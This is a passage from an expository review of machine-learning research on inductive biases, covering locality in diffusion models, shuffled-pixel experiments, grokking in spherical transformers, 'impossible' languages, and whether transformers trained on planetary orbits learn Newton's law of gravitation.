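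Levine and Weiss trained their U-Nets on the same pictures, so the differences between the networks can't come from the data. This refutes the idea that data statistics alone determine what a model generates. Lukoianov and colleagues, however, mostly make a narrower claim about where locality comes from, and they accept in their final abstract that architecture influences the quality of the pictures. Levine and Weiss's training set of 1,000 faces is also very small, and a network that can memorise 1,000 pictures may be unable to memorise 100,000. Their comparisons of faces rely on looking at samples instead of measuring them.

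### Pictures with a few fixed values

*A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (Bechara, Neogi and colleagues, November 2026) avoided the problem of choosing a patch width by testing networks built to use only a window three, five or seven pixels across. Locality was therefore a hard bias of known size. In these models, each pixel takes one of K fixed values, and noise replaces some pixels' values with random ones.

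The best estimate again averages over training patches, but the weight of a patch now depends on how many of its pixels differ from the noisy ones. Each mismatch divides the weight by

1 + αK / (1 − α)

where α is the probability that the noise process leaves a pixel alone. With two values and α at 0.5, the divisor is 3. At 0.9 it is 19, so close matches matter more as the noise falls. Without the window, the formula copies here too. When Bechara and colleagues ran it with up to eight values, more than 98.8 per cent of the pixels in every finished picture agreed with the nearest training picture.

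For CIFAR-10 with eight values and 5,000 training pictures, the trained network and the formula gave the same most likely value for a pixel 92 per cent of the time with the smallest window, 89 per cent with the middle one and 82 per cent with the largest. Their probabilities diverged much more. The KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical, rose from 0.02 with the smallest window to 1.70 with the largest.

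Bechara and colleagues attribute the growing gap to a shortage of examples. A three-by-three window has 8⁹ possible contents, about 134 million, and a seven-by-seven window has 8⁴⁹, about 10⁴⁴, while 5,000 pictures supply only about five million patches. In larger windows, nearly every patch the network processes is absent from the training data, and the network generalises from similar patches in a way the formula leaves out. More training pictures reduced the gap. Locality and equivariance therefore predict the network's output well only when the training data cover most of the window's possible contents. When the data cover less, some further bias of the network or its training must also affect the output.

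The theory fails more clearly for masked diffusion, in which the noise hides pixels instead of changing them. The visible pixels contain no noise, so the best estimate uses only training patches that match all of them. When no patch matches, the formula gives no answer, but trained networks still give one. Even when Bechara and colleagues kept only the cases with an exact match, the KL divergence for CIFAR-10 with eight values was 0.71 with the smallest window and 4.20 with the middle one.

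Bechara and colleagues repaired the formula by letting imperfect matches count a little, which reduced those figures to 0.04 and 0.11. The repair made the fit very slightly worse on MNIST with the smallest window, where exact matches are plentiful. The penalty for each mismatch no longer follows from the noise process. They fitted it to the trained networks, so the repaired formula describes how those networks generalise but isn't evidence that the constraints predict it.

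### When two explanations predict the same picture

In a varied collection of photographs, nearby pixels are closely related and the same small patterns can occur anywhere. A network whose design forces it to be local and equivariant will exploit this, and so will a flexible network that learned it from the data. If both explanations predict nearly the same picture, a match of 0.95 can't show which is right. It does support the patch mosaic as a description of what the network does, since the mosaic follows from locality whether the locality was built in or learned.

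Telling whether locality comes from a network's design or its training data requires changing one while keeping the other fixed, and the results differ between networks. For the U-Net, the added W is strong evidence that locality is learned, since the same design learned to connect distant pixels once the training data made this useful. The ResNet's limit of 17 by 17 pixels is a hard bias, but nothing in its design requires the patches to shrink to three pixels in the last steps. That part of its locality must come from training, and the Wiener filter shows how the data could cause it.

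The data can't be the whole explanation for either network. The copying formula uses the same training pictures, with the same pixel correlations, but produces nothing new. Something else has to keep the network from reaching that formula and lead it to general patterns instead. Lukoianov and colleagues supply this constraint through an assumption about the learner, that the network's response to each pixel is the same for every picture. In real networks, limited capacity and a preference for simple functions are plausible candidates. "Deep Image Prior" had already shown that a convolutional network fits the broad structure of a single picture before its noise.

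People gave the U-Net a design that makes exact copying difficult, and the training pictures determined which pixels it uses together. The ResNet is a sharper test. If its reach is a hard limit, its map for the pictures with the W should contain only the part of the letter within that reach. Shuffling the pixels of every training picture in the same fixed way would be an even stronger test, because it would preserve all the correlations but scatter the related pixels across the picture.

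## Tests in which the built-in assumption is false

If a design helps because it assumes something true about the data, it should stop helping when the data no longer fit the assumption. Researchers can test this by keeping the learner the same and changing the task so that the assumption is false. They also need to test a second learner that doesn't make the assumption, because the new task may be harder for any learner. If only the first learner gets worse, its earlier success depended on the assumption. This doesn't show that people have to supply the assumption, since another learner might learn it from data. It also doesn't show that the first learner could never recover with more examples.

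### Shuffled pixels

The simplest test rearranges the pixels at random, in the same way for every training and test picture. Anyone who knew the rearrangement could undo it, so the pictures lose no information, but neighbouring pixels now usually come from different parts of the original picture.

Shuffling the pixels can change a fully connected network's accuracy only by chance. The network has a separate weight for each pixel, and the weights start at random, so it has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. Training it on shuffled pictures is equivalent to training it on the originals with the first layer's weights relabelled. A convolutional network's window, however, now covers pixels from scattered parts of the original picture, and the edges and corners that used to recur in different places are gone.

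*Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data* (Ivan, 2019) measured the effect with a deep convolutional network and with a fully connected network that had only the convolutional network's last few layers. The table gives their accuracy on test pictures.

| Pictures | Convolutional, natural | Convolutional, shuffled | Fully connected, natural | Fully connected, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
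| MNIST | 99.5% | 98.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| FashionMNIST | 94.3% | 89.6% | 91.0% | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.9% | 57.3% | 59.3% | 59.3% |

On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network is almost 30 percentage points more accurate than a network without convolution when the pictures are natural, and two points less accurate when they are shuffled. On MNIST too, shuffling more than triples the convolutional network's errors, although its accuracy falls only slightly. On an easy task, the drop in accuracy can therefore understate how much a network relied on an assumption.

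Even on shuffled CIFAR-10, the convolutional network does far better than the 10 per cent expected from guessing, because pictures of the same class still resemble one another pixel by pixel and the last layers can use that. Window size also affects accuracy. When Ivan replaced the stack of convolutions with two layers whose windows sample pixels four apart, accuracy on the shuffled pictures rose to 62 per cent, higher than the fully connected network's. Convolution can therefore improve accuracy even when neighbouring pixels have no special relation to each other.

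Ivan used only one size of training set, so the figures don't show where accuracy would level off. Theory suggests that shuffling mainly slows learning. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) shows that infinitely wide convolutional networks can escape the curse of dimensionality, the very rapid growth in the number of examples needed as inputs get larger, if the function they have to learn is local, and shuffling removes that locality.

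### Local filters that nobody built in

A fully connected network could copy a convolutional one by setting most of its weights to zero and repeating the rest. Its 59.3 per cent accuracy on natural CIFAR-10 pictures suggests that it did not learn to do this. In *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) looked for data that would make a fully connected network learn convolutional structure.

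A network with 100 hidden units learned to tell apart two classes of generated, blotchy pictures, 28 pixels square, with more than 98 per cent accuracy. The classes differed in how far apart two pixels could be and still tend to match. About half of the hidden units ended up with sizeable weights only in one small area of the picture. In larger networks these areas were spread across the whole picture, and the weight patterns resembled the filters of a convolutional network trained on the same task.

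The pictures had the same statistics everywhere and sharp edges. To find out whether the edges mattered, Ingrosso and Goldt drew a second set of pictures, which looked blurred, from a Gaussian distribution with exactly the same correlations between pairs of pixels. The network classified them almost as well, but its units developed wave patterns that stretched across the whole picture. Local filters therefore form only when the pictures have structure beyond pair correlations, such as relations among four pixels at once.

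This seems to conflict with the Wiener filter, which becomes local from pair correlations alone. The tasks probably explain the difference, since a network that removes noise has to estimate a pixel at a specific place in the picture, while a class label describes the whole picture.

Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, made the condition more exact. For a pixel value x with a mean of zero, the excess kurtosis is

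E[x⁴] / (E[x²])² − 3

where E stands for the average. It is 0 for a Gaussian and −2, the lowest possible value, for a pixel that is −1 or 1 with equal probability. Lufkin and colleagues derived equations for the early training of a single unit and concluded that a sufficiently negative value produces local weights, while a sufficiently positive one prevents them. Being non-Gaussian is therefore not enough. In 26 of 28 simulated runs with pixels of −1 and 1, the equations also predicted exactly where the unit's weights would peak. Networks with ten units mostly followed the same rule, though some of their units kept wave patterns.

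A network without built-in locality can thus learn it from data, but perhaps only from unusually large amounts. One of Ingrosso and Goldt's networks trained on 40 million pictures of 400 pixels each, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures. They acknowledge that fully connected networks don't develop local structure in ordinary image classification without special training techniques.

### A constraint that suits addition

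Small networks trained on arithmetic sometimes get every training example right early, stay near chance on new examples for thousands more passes through the data, and then suddenly get those right too. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. The usual example is modular addition, in which a network takes two numbers from 0 to 112 and outputs the remainder when their sum is divided by 113.

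The task is like telling the time on a clock with 113 hours, where adding a number means turning the hand. Researchers who examined the internals of trained networks found that they represent numbers as angles in much this way. A vector's direction is enough to represent an angle, so Yildirim (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, built transformers that can't use its length. After each step, the program rescales the network's internal vector to a length of one, which puts it on the surface of a sphere. Standard transformers also normalise their vectors, but they can learn to rescale them afterwards.

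Each network trained on 30 per cent of the possible pairs. The table shows how many passes through the data each network took to generalise, averaged over ten runs.

| Task | Standard network | Spherical network |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, slow learning rate | 54,160 | 2,480 |
| Addition, faster learning rate | 7,800 | 820 |
| Multiplication (to 95% accuracy) | 28,220 | 2,200 |
| Combining two permutations of five objects | 39,900 (8 of 10 runs succeeded) | No success in 10 runs of 100,000 |

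On addition and multiplication, the spherical networks' accuracy on new pairs rose with their accuracy on the training pairs. They still had to learn the angles, so the constraint didn't supply the solution. The successful addition networks, spherical or not, stayed more than 99 per cent accurate when Yildirim kept only their five strongest wave frequencies, so the constraint led networks to the same solution sooner.

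The permutations serve as a control. On them, the spherical networks memorised all the training pairs but stayed near chance on the rest. A constraint that merely made training smoother should have helped here too, so this failure suggests that the speed-up on addition does not reflect a generally better transformer. Unlike addition, combining permutations depends on order. Swapping the first two cups and then the last two gives a different result from swapping the last two first. Networks that learn to combine permutations use more complicated structures than angles on a circle.

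However, the control changes several things at once. The permutation task is harder, and Yildirim had to raise the learning rate before even the standard networks could learn it. Addition modulo 120 would have been a closer comparison, because five objects have 120 permutations and both tasks could have used the same settings.

The failure also doesn't show that a solution on the sphere is impossible. Each permutation can be written as a five-by-five grid of zeros and ones with exactly five ones, so all 120 grids have the same length, and rescaling them to length one loses no information. The difficulty is more likely in combining the permutations, or in learning to combine them. The limit on what a transformer can compute in one pass can't be the cause, because it applies to long sequences and this task uses pairs. Yildirim first denies claiming that the constraint and the task are incompatible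 in principle, but later suggests that they are. Ten runs of limited length support only the first, more cautious position.

A good match between the constraint and the task is at most part of the explanation. In *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026) tried ordinary normalisation at different places in a transformer learning the same modular addition. Normalising the input to the feedforward layer made the network generalise fastest. When they normalised only the inputs that set the strength of attention, the network did not generalise within 10,000 passes, which was worse than with no normalisation.

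In a second experiment, Yildirim forced attention to give equal weight to every token, which was meant to stop the network from using the order of its two inputs. Order does not matter in addition, and on that task the delay disappeared. On permutations, a network that ignored order could get at most about two thirds of the test pairs right, because it would have to give the same answer for both orders. But standard networks with equal attention got 99 per cent right, so the design had not enforced the assumption that order is irrelevant. Information about order must have reached the output another way, most likely through the position information that transformers add to each token.

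### "Impossible" languages

Noam Chomsky and other linguists have claimed that languages no human could acquire are as easy for large language models to learn as human languages are. If so, the models lack whatever bias lets people learn human languages. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, tested the claim by altering English text and training GPT-2 small, an early language model, from scratch on each version.

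They scored the models by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. For each language, they trained five models and tested them on 10,000 sentences at several stages of training.

| Change to the English sentences | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| A new random order for every sentence | Highest |
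| One fixed reordering for each sentence length | Next highest |
| A fixed reordering within windows of 3, 5 or 10 tokens | Rises with the window; close to English at 3 |
| Every second token first, then the rest | Close to English |
| All or part of the sentence reversed | Close to the control |
| Verb marker moved four tokens or four words later | Barely above the control |

The first row is weak evidence about the model's bias. Ten different words have about 3.6 million possible orders, and choosing one at random adds as much as 21.8 bits of unpredictable information. That alone can multiply a perfect predictor's perplexity by 4.5. The fixed reorderings are a fairer test because they are reversible, so a perfect predictor would score the same on them as on English, and any gap must come from the learner.

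The verb markers tested a rule that depends on counting. In the control language, a marker for singular or plural comes directly after the verb. In the two altered languages, it comes four tokens or four words later. The models learned all three rules but predicted the marker most confidently in the control. Counting words was harder than counting tokens. Kallini and colleagues also swapped internal activity between sentences with singular and plural subjects, and found that all the models carried the subject's number forward in the same way. The control model did this almost perfectly after about 1,500 training steps, earlier than the others.

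They attribute the preference for English to information locality, the tendency for words that help predict each other to appear close together. Learning to predict the next token from the previous ones may favour languages with this property. The results for different window sizes fit this account, since larger windows scatter related words further apart.

*Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same results. It argues that the models learned several impossible languages easily and had real trouble only with random shuffling, and that a second study with similar languages found the same. It adds that language models need many orders of magnitude more text than children do.

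Much of the dispute is about which comparison matters. Kallini and colleagues asked whether English is easier for the model than the altered languages, and found that it is, which counts against the claim that the model learns everything equally well. Their critics ask whether the altered languages are as hard for a model as they supposedly are for people. The slight disadvantage in perplexity is much too small to show that. A soft bias would produce a disadvantage of this kind, and the models overcame most of it within ordinary training.

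Another objection concerns the control. *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (2025) cites a reply by Hunter with the
 claim in its title that Kallini and colleagues "do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones". Constituents are the phrases that make up a sentence. Some linguists behind the original claim say that human grammar refers to phrases, while impossible grammars refer to the positions of words. But the control's rule, which puts the marker directly after the verb, is also about position, with a count of zero words. The experiment therefore compared a short distance with a longer one. A better control would put the marker after the verb's object, however many words the object has.

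None of these experiments shows that the preference belongs to the architecture alone. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2025) kept a network's architecture and gave it a different prior. They sampled many artificial languages from a distribution that favours certain kinds of rules, and adjusted the network's starting weights until it could learn any of them with a little training. The network could then learn new languages of that kind from few examples. People chose the distribution, so this is a human-supplied soft bias. Training the same architecture on an impossible language from two sets of starting weights, each with a different prior, would separate the effect of the prior from that of the architecture.

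### Biases tuned for one task and tried on another

The sphere was one researcher's guess at a bias that suits addition. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, instead searched for a suitable bias by computer. They replaced a transformer's activation function, and in some versions part of its attention formula, with a curve of adjustable shape. They fitted the weights to most of the data and the curve to a held-out part. Several networks shared one curve so that it wouldn't suit only one set of weights. They then froze the curve and trained new networks from scratch, on the same task or a different one.

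On eight small algorithmic tasks, such as adding four-digit numbers, checking whether parentheses balance and looking up an item in a list, the tuned designs learned faster and varied less between runs. Addition and nested arithmetic took a third to half of the usual training. But few of the gains carried over to other tasks, except between closely related ones, such as addition with the digits in normal and reversed order. Many tuned designs did worse than a standard transformer on tasks they weren't tuned for.

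Most of these comparisons measure how quickly networks learn. Teney and colleagues compared accuracy across tasks after a fixed number of steps, such as 300 for modular addition and 700 for ordinary addition, because several of the networks eventually reached perfect scores. A design that does poorly after 300 steps might catch up later, so the results are evidence that different designs learn different tasks faster, but they don't show that a design limits the accuracy a network can eventually reach.

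On English text and computer code, the gains were much smaller and transferred well. Teney and colleagues tuned a curve on a two-layer model and reused it in a twelve-layer model trained on web text, which lowered the loss from 3.72 to 3.68. Training with the exact curve took almost three times as long, but a polynomial approximation reached 3.69 in about the normal time. The standard transformer is therefore close to a good design for language, though at least one similar design is better, and it is further from a good design for arithmetic.

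These models are tiny by current standards, and Teney and colleagues accept that the differences may vanish with more data. They also leave open whether a design that suits arithmetic must be worse at other tasks. They suggest tuning one curve on several tasks at once, which would show whether the tasks themselves conflict or whether the conflict comes from tuning for only one.

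## Testing whether a model trained on orbits has learned Newton's laws

In the 17th century Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus, which is enough to predict where a planet will be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also explains how objects fall on Earth. Accurate predictions of orbits can't show whether a network relies on a general law like Newton's, on the geometry of ellipses, or on shortcuts that work only for orbits like those in its training data.

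In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) use a test they call an inductive bias probe to examine how a trained network extrapolates from only a few examples of a new task. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that any learner has to favour some functions over others, and they argue that a network that has learned a world model should favour functions of that model's states.

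### How the inductive bias probe works

The researcher first chooses a world model, which gives each input x a state φ(x). In one of Vafa and colleagues' tests, an agent starts at position 1 on a line of five positions. An input is a list of its moves (left, right or stay), and the state is the position where it ends up. The researcher gives every state a random label of 0 or 1, adapts the trained network to a small set of labelled inputs, and records its predictions for other inputs. Repeating this with 100 datasets gives two scores:

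R-IB = P(m(x) = m(x′), given that φ(x) = φ(x′))

D-IB = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′), given that φ(x) ≠ φ(x′))

Here m(x) is the adapted network's prediction for x, and P is the share of cases across all datasets and pairs of inputs. R-IB is high if the network gives the same answer for inputs in the same state, and D-IB is high if it often gives different answers for inputs in different states.

The inputs "stay, right" and "right, stay" both end at position 2, while "right, right" and "right, right, stay" both end at position 3. Suppose the network is trained on labels for only "stay, right" and "right, right, stay". A learner that tracks position copies each label to the other input with the same end position. A learner that uses only the last move copies the label of "stay, right" to "right, right", and the label of "right, right, stay" to "right, stay". The table lists their predictions for the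 four inputs in the order above.

| Labels of positions 2 and 3 | Learner using position | Learner using the last move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |

The position learner has an R-IB of 1 and a D-IB of 0.5, since two random labels agree half the time. The last-move learner has an R-IB of 0.5 and a D-IB of 0.25. Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, which would give the position learner 1 on both scores and the last-move learner an R-IB of 0 and a D-IB of 0.5. Neither score means much without the other, because on this scale a learner that always answers 0 gets an R-IB of 1 and a D-IB of 0, while one that tosses a coin for every input gets an R-IB of 0 and a D-IB of 1.

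### Results for the line and for Othello

Vafa and colleagues pre-trained five kinds of network to predict the next move on the line and in Othello, a game in which two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board. Afterwards, each network's top choice was a legal move every time on the line and more than 99 per cent of the time in Othello. The networks did much worse on the probe.

| Network | Line, R-IB | Line, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
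|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Transformer without pre-training | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

The first four networks, which keep a running summary, all beat the transformer on the line task. Pre-training on 20 million Othello games did not change the transformer's R-IB and lowered its D-IB.

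Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks group boards by which moves are legal, since predicting moves requires nothing more. The transformer's D-IB was 0.46 for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs whose legal moves differed. The other networks showed the same pattern. When they trained a network to draw the board, it often got the discs wrong but still drew a board with the same legal moves as the real one.

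The scores also depend on how many labelled examples the researcher uses to adapt the network. On Othello, increasing the number from 10 to 500 lowered the transformer's R-IB score from 0.86 to 0.58 and raised its D-IB score from 0.36 to 0.85.

Vafa and colleagues' tables show that networks with better probe scores are worse at learning new tasks about the board, such as telling which player has more discs, contrary to the paper's claim. They combine the scores as R-IB / (1 − D-IB) and report the size of its correlation with performance on the new tasks, up to 0.97, but not its sign. Recalculating the correlations from the published scores gives the same sizes and shows that networks with higher combined scores made larger errors. Much of this correlation comes from an RNN without pre-training, which has a D-IB of 0.99 and learns the new tasks badly, but the direction is the same among the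 five pre-trained networks. Pre-training also raised the transformer's accuracy at telling who has more discs from 75 to 96 per cent, so the transformer had evidently learned something useful about the board that the probe missed.

### Orbits and forces

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each, leaving out the planets' pull on one another. They recorded positions every week or every six months and divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so that each position became a pair of tokens. They then trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next token.

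The transformer's predictions had an R² above 0.9999, but planets move so little between observations that repeating the last position would score above 0.998. The transformer had still learned a great deal about how planets move, since its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the last position.

The states here are continuous and consist of relative positions, relative velocities and masses. Vafa and colleagues adapted the transformer to 100 small datasets whose outputs were simple functions of the state, and compared it with an "oracle" that received the true state. The transformer often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

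The researchers also tested the transformer on gravity directly. Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its star as F = G m₁m₂ / r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers fine-tuned the transformer (trained it further) on the orbits of the Sun's eight planets, giving it the true force at 1 per cent of the points. It predicted the force poorly at the other points, while an oracle that averaged the forces at the two most similar known states did well.

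In a larger test with 10,000 systems, the transformer predicted only the size of the force, and a program then searched for a formula that matched its predictions, a technique called symbolic regression. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of the transformer's predictions, none of them Newton's law, but it found Newton's law every time from the oracle's predictions. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. However, one of the formulas is cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). If m₁ is the planet's mass in solar masses, which is at most 0.001 in these data, this formula is practically a constant. The results are better evidence that no simple formula fits the predictions than that the transformer uses five laws.

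The size of the force is also an awkward target because it can't be worked out from the positions alone. It depends on the planet's mass, which leaves almost no trace in these orbits because the star barely moves and the planets don't affect one another. Vafa and colleagues eased this problem by supplying two known forces from every test orbit. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the formula was still wrong. In the test on the Sun's planets, they scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which removes the masses altogether. The transformer failed there too, so missing masses can't be the main explanation.

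### Three changes to the design

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause in the transformer's design. Each of the 7,000 bins starts with its own random list of numbers, so nothing tells the network that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. When they tried to recover a bin's coordinate from its learned numbers with a linear formula, the R² was only 0.86. A network that can't place a planet precisely will struggle to compute its distance from the star. In experiments with a simple wave, they found

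1 − R² ≈ 0.52 V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D the number of training tokens. By this formula, doubling the number of bins takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the same quality.

They therefore gave the network coordinates as ordinary numbers. But small errors then built up when the network continued an orbit from its own predictions, and its predicted planets crashed into the star or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training taught the network to correct such errors. With suitable noise, it predicted better than networks using bins at every dataset size they tried. Without noise, networks using bins could predict better on large datasets, which may explain why Vafa and colleagues preferred bins.

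The third change was to the context length, the number of past positions the network can use. Newton's law determines a planet's acceleration, so for short steps the current and previous positions are enough to predict the next one. Liu and colleagues trained networks with different context lengths and tested which quantities a linear formula could recover from their internal activity. The table gives approximate R² values for the best layer.

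| Context length | Force | Shape and orientation of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

Liu and colleagues call the first network Newtonian and the second Keplerian. The Keplerian network predicted better over long stretches, so the constraint that made the force easy to read in the Newtonian network also made its forecasts worse. They attribute this to noise, which affects a rule based on two points more than an ellipse fitted to many. If two positions each have an independent error of size s, continuing the straight line through them gives an error of √5 s, or about 2.2 s, even before accounting for gravity.

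### How much of the force readout follows from good predictions

A formula fitted to a network's internal activity while its weights stay fixed is called a probe, and Liu and colleagues used linear ones. A high score shows that the activity contains the quantity in a form that weighted sums can extract. Accurate prediction may be enough to produce this. If r₀, r₁ and r₂ are a planet's previous, current and next positions, and Δt is the time between them, then

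(r₂ − 2r₁ + r₀) / Δt² ≈ acceleration

and the acceleration is the force divided by the planet's mass. The network with a context length of 2 receives r₀ and r₁ and outputs r₂. If some layer holds all three in linear form, a linear probe can recover the force by subtraction, whatever method produced r₂.

For many of Liu and colleagues' orbits, this approximation is excellent. Their time step is 0.2, and a circular orbit of radius 1 takes about 6.3 in the same units. On that orbit, the subtraction gives an acceleration only 0.3 per cent too small. But on the tightest and most elongated orbit in their data, the true acceleration at the closest approach is 100, and the subtraction gives 19. Such large values weigh heavily in R², so a score of 0.999 probably requires more than subtraction. This supports Liu and colleagues' interpretation. So does the fact that the network with the longer context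 predicts orbits even better but has a lower force score.

But in their simplified data, every star has the same mass, so the force depends only on the planet's current position, which the network receives as input. A wide layer computes many nonlinear functions of its input even with random weights, and a linear probe may be able to combine them into the force. Running the same probe on an untrained network would show how much of the score comes from training. When the star's mass is known, two positions a known time apart also usually determine the whole ellipse. Both networks therefore receive enough information to compute the force and the ellipse, and the probe shows which of these each network represents in a simple form.

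*A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems* (2025) suggests that a transformer could predict orbits perfectly while using a force that differs from Newton's. A transformer that predicts one step at a time resembles a program that solves equations of motion in fixed steps, so in principle it could learn a slightly altered law whose steps land exactly on the observed positions. Its force would differ most from Newton's where the steps are long compared with the timescale of the motion.

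The designers also knew which law they wanted. They chose a context length of 2 because Newton's equation involves acceleration, but two positions would not be enough if the stars had different masses. Suppose a planet is at distance 1 from a star whose pull is equally likely to be 1 or 2. Over one step, gravity shifts the planet by 0.04 or 0.08. The network can't tell from two positions which star the planet is orbiting, so its best single prediction is 0.06, which is wrong by 0.02 either way, however much data it gets. A third position would reveal the star's mass. Vafa and colleagues' data included stars of different masses and two step lengths, so a context of two positions would have limited the accuracy of predictions there.

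Still, the number 2 contains no information about how gravity weakens with distance, so the network had to learn that from the orbits. A proper test would be to train new networks on simulated worlds where gravity falls as 1/r or 1/r³. Kreiman and colleagues did something similar with molecules, and the network's attention followed whichever law was in the data.

### Whether the network uses what a probe finds

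A network may not use a quantity in its predictions even when a probe can read that quantity from the network. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, give an extreme example using a simulated cart that has to swing up a pole and balance it. They gave a planning program the true state of the cart and pole, but added noise to the rules it used to predict the next state. Probes still recovered the state perfectly (R² = 1), but the predictions and the program's performance got worse.

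The researchers also tested three well-known systems that learn an internal model of their surroundings in order to act. They compared the internal state each system predicted with the one it formed after seeing what happened, and found that none solved its tasks by modelling the dynamics faithfully. One system, TD-MPC2, scored well from images on the cart task and a pendulum task, but its performance dropped sharply when the researchers removed the parts trained on reward and made it plan with its predictions alone.

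Showing that a network uses a particular method therefore takes more than a probe. In *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024) set four criteria. A probe should be able to read the method's intermediate quantity, the network should perform better where it encodes that quantity better, and the quantity should pass a weak and a strong causal test. They applied these criteria to transformers that predict the motion of a weight on a spring. They conclude that the transformers use the matrix exponential, a standard numerical method that multiplies the current position and velocity by a fixed table of numbers to get the next ones. Nobody gave the transformers this method. The same criteria would be a good next test for Liu and colleagues' networks, since altering the encoded force should change the predicted orbit by a calculable amount.

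### Whether fine-tuning destroys the evidence

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) attribute Vafa and colleagues' result to fine-tuning, which changes the network it is supposed to measure. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, they repeated the orbit experiment and compared several ways of extracting the force from the transformer on 50 test sets outside the range of its training data.

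| Method | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw inputs | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on the unchanged transformer | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole transformer | 0.05 |

A correlation of 0.91 corresponds to an R² of about 0.83, close to the 0.9 that Liu and colleagues found for long contexts. The model therefore encoded the force before fine-tuning, but only approximately. The probe's average error was 24.5 per cent, and symbolic regression on its output gave 1/r² plus a leftover term.

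Fine-tuning made speed and distance, but not the star's mass, harder to read from the transformer's activity. Internò and colleagues attribute this to narrow data, because all the stars in their copy of the fine-tuning set had the same mass. Narrow data can't explain everything, since Vafa and colleagues describe their larger test as using stars of varied mass, and the transformer failed that test too.

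Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. Internò and colleagues trained networks to predict a simulated supernova, and the networks did so badly. A linear probe for the total internal energy had an average error of 140 per cent, while full fine-tuning reduced the error to 18 per cent. The fine-tuned network must have learned to predict the energy mostly from the energy labels.

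However, their own theory weakens the case for linear probes. They derive a bound of the form

probe error ≤ C₁ × prediction error + C₂ × K² × variance of the state + a small term

where C₁ and C₂ are constants, and K measures how far the quantity is from a linear function of the state. If K is small, any network that predicts well enough will pass the probe. A pass is then a consequence of good prediction, and it doesn't show that the network relies on a law.

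Vafa and colleagues measure how a network learns, and Internò and colleagues measure what information it contains, so both can be right. If further training erases the network's information about the force instead of building on it, the network lacks an inductive bias towards Newton's law in that kind of training, even though it had the information beforehand. The comparison would be fairer if a frozen network with a linear readout were given the same few labels as a fine-tuned one.

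A later experiment suggests that changes to the design help only partly. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, trained similar transformers on 100,000 orbits, then fine-tuned them with 25 force labels per orbit. They scored the direction of the predicted force by its cosine similarity with the true direction. The plain transformer scored 0.34. A version that used positions relative to the star, and whose training also rewarded consistent changes in its internal activity over time, scored 0.54. That is still poor, because the force always points straight at the star and a score of 0.54 is equivalent to a constant error of about 57 degrees. Each score comes from a single pre-training run.

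Christou and colleagues had more success with orbits. They trained some transformers to also predict angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. This cut the average squared error of the forecasts over five runs from 0.86 to 0.14, with an improvement in every run. But it beat the control, which predicted a quantity that changes along the orbit, in only three of the five runs, so it isn't clear how much of the benefit comes from the conservation law.

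### How much physics other systems received

Systems that do rediscover physical laws have usually started with a good deal of physics. In 2009 Schmidt and Lipson reported that their program had found laws of motion in measurements of pendulums and springs without prior knowledge of physics. Hillar and Sommer showed in 2012 that the program's way of scoring formulas already contained Newton's second law and Hamilton's equations, a reformulation of Newton's mechanics. SINDy, which Brunton, Proctor and Kutz published in 2016, finds the few terms that describe a system's motion, but the user has to supply the variables and a list of candidate terms.

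The success closest to the orbit problem came in 2022, when Lemos and colleagues trained a network on 30 years of real positions of the Sun, planets and major moons. Symbolic regression on the network recovered Newton's law of gravitation. The designers had built in Newton's second law of motion, his third law (that bodies exert equal and opposite forces on each other), and the assumption that physics is the same in every place and direction. The masses and the way the force weakens with distance came from the data. Vafa and colleagues cite this result as a reason to build such assumptions in.

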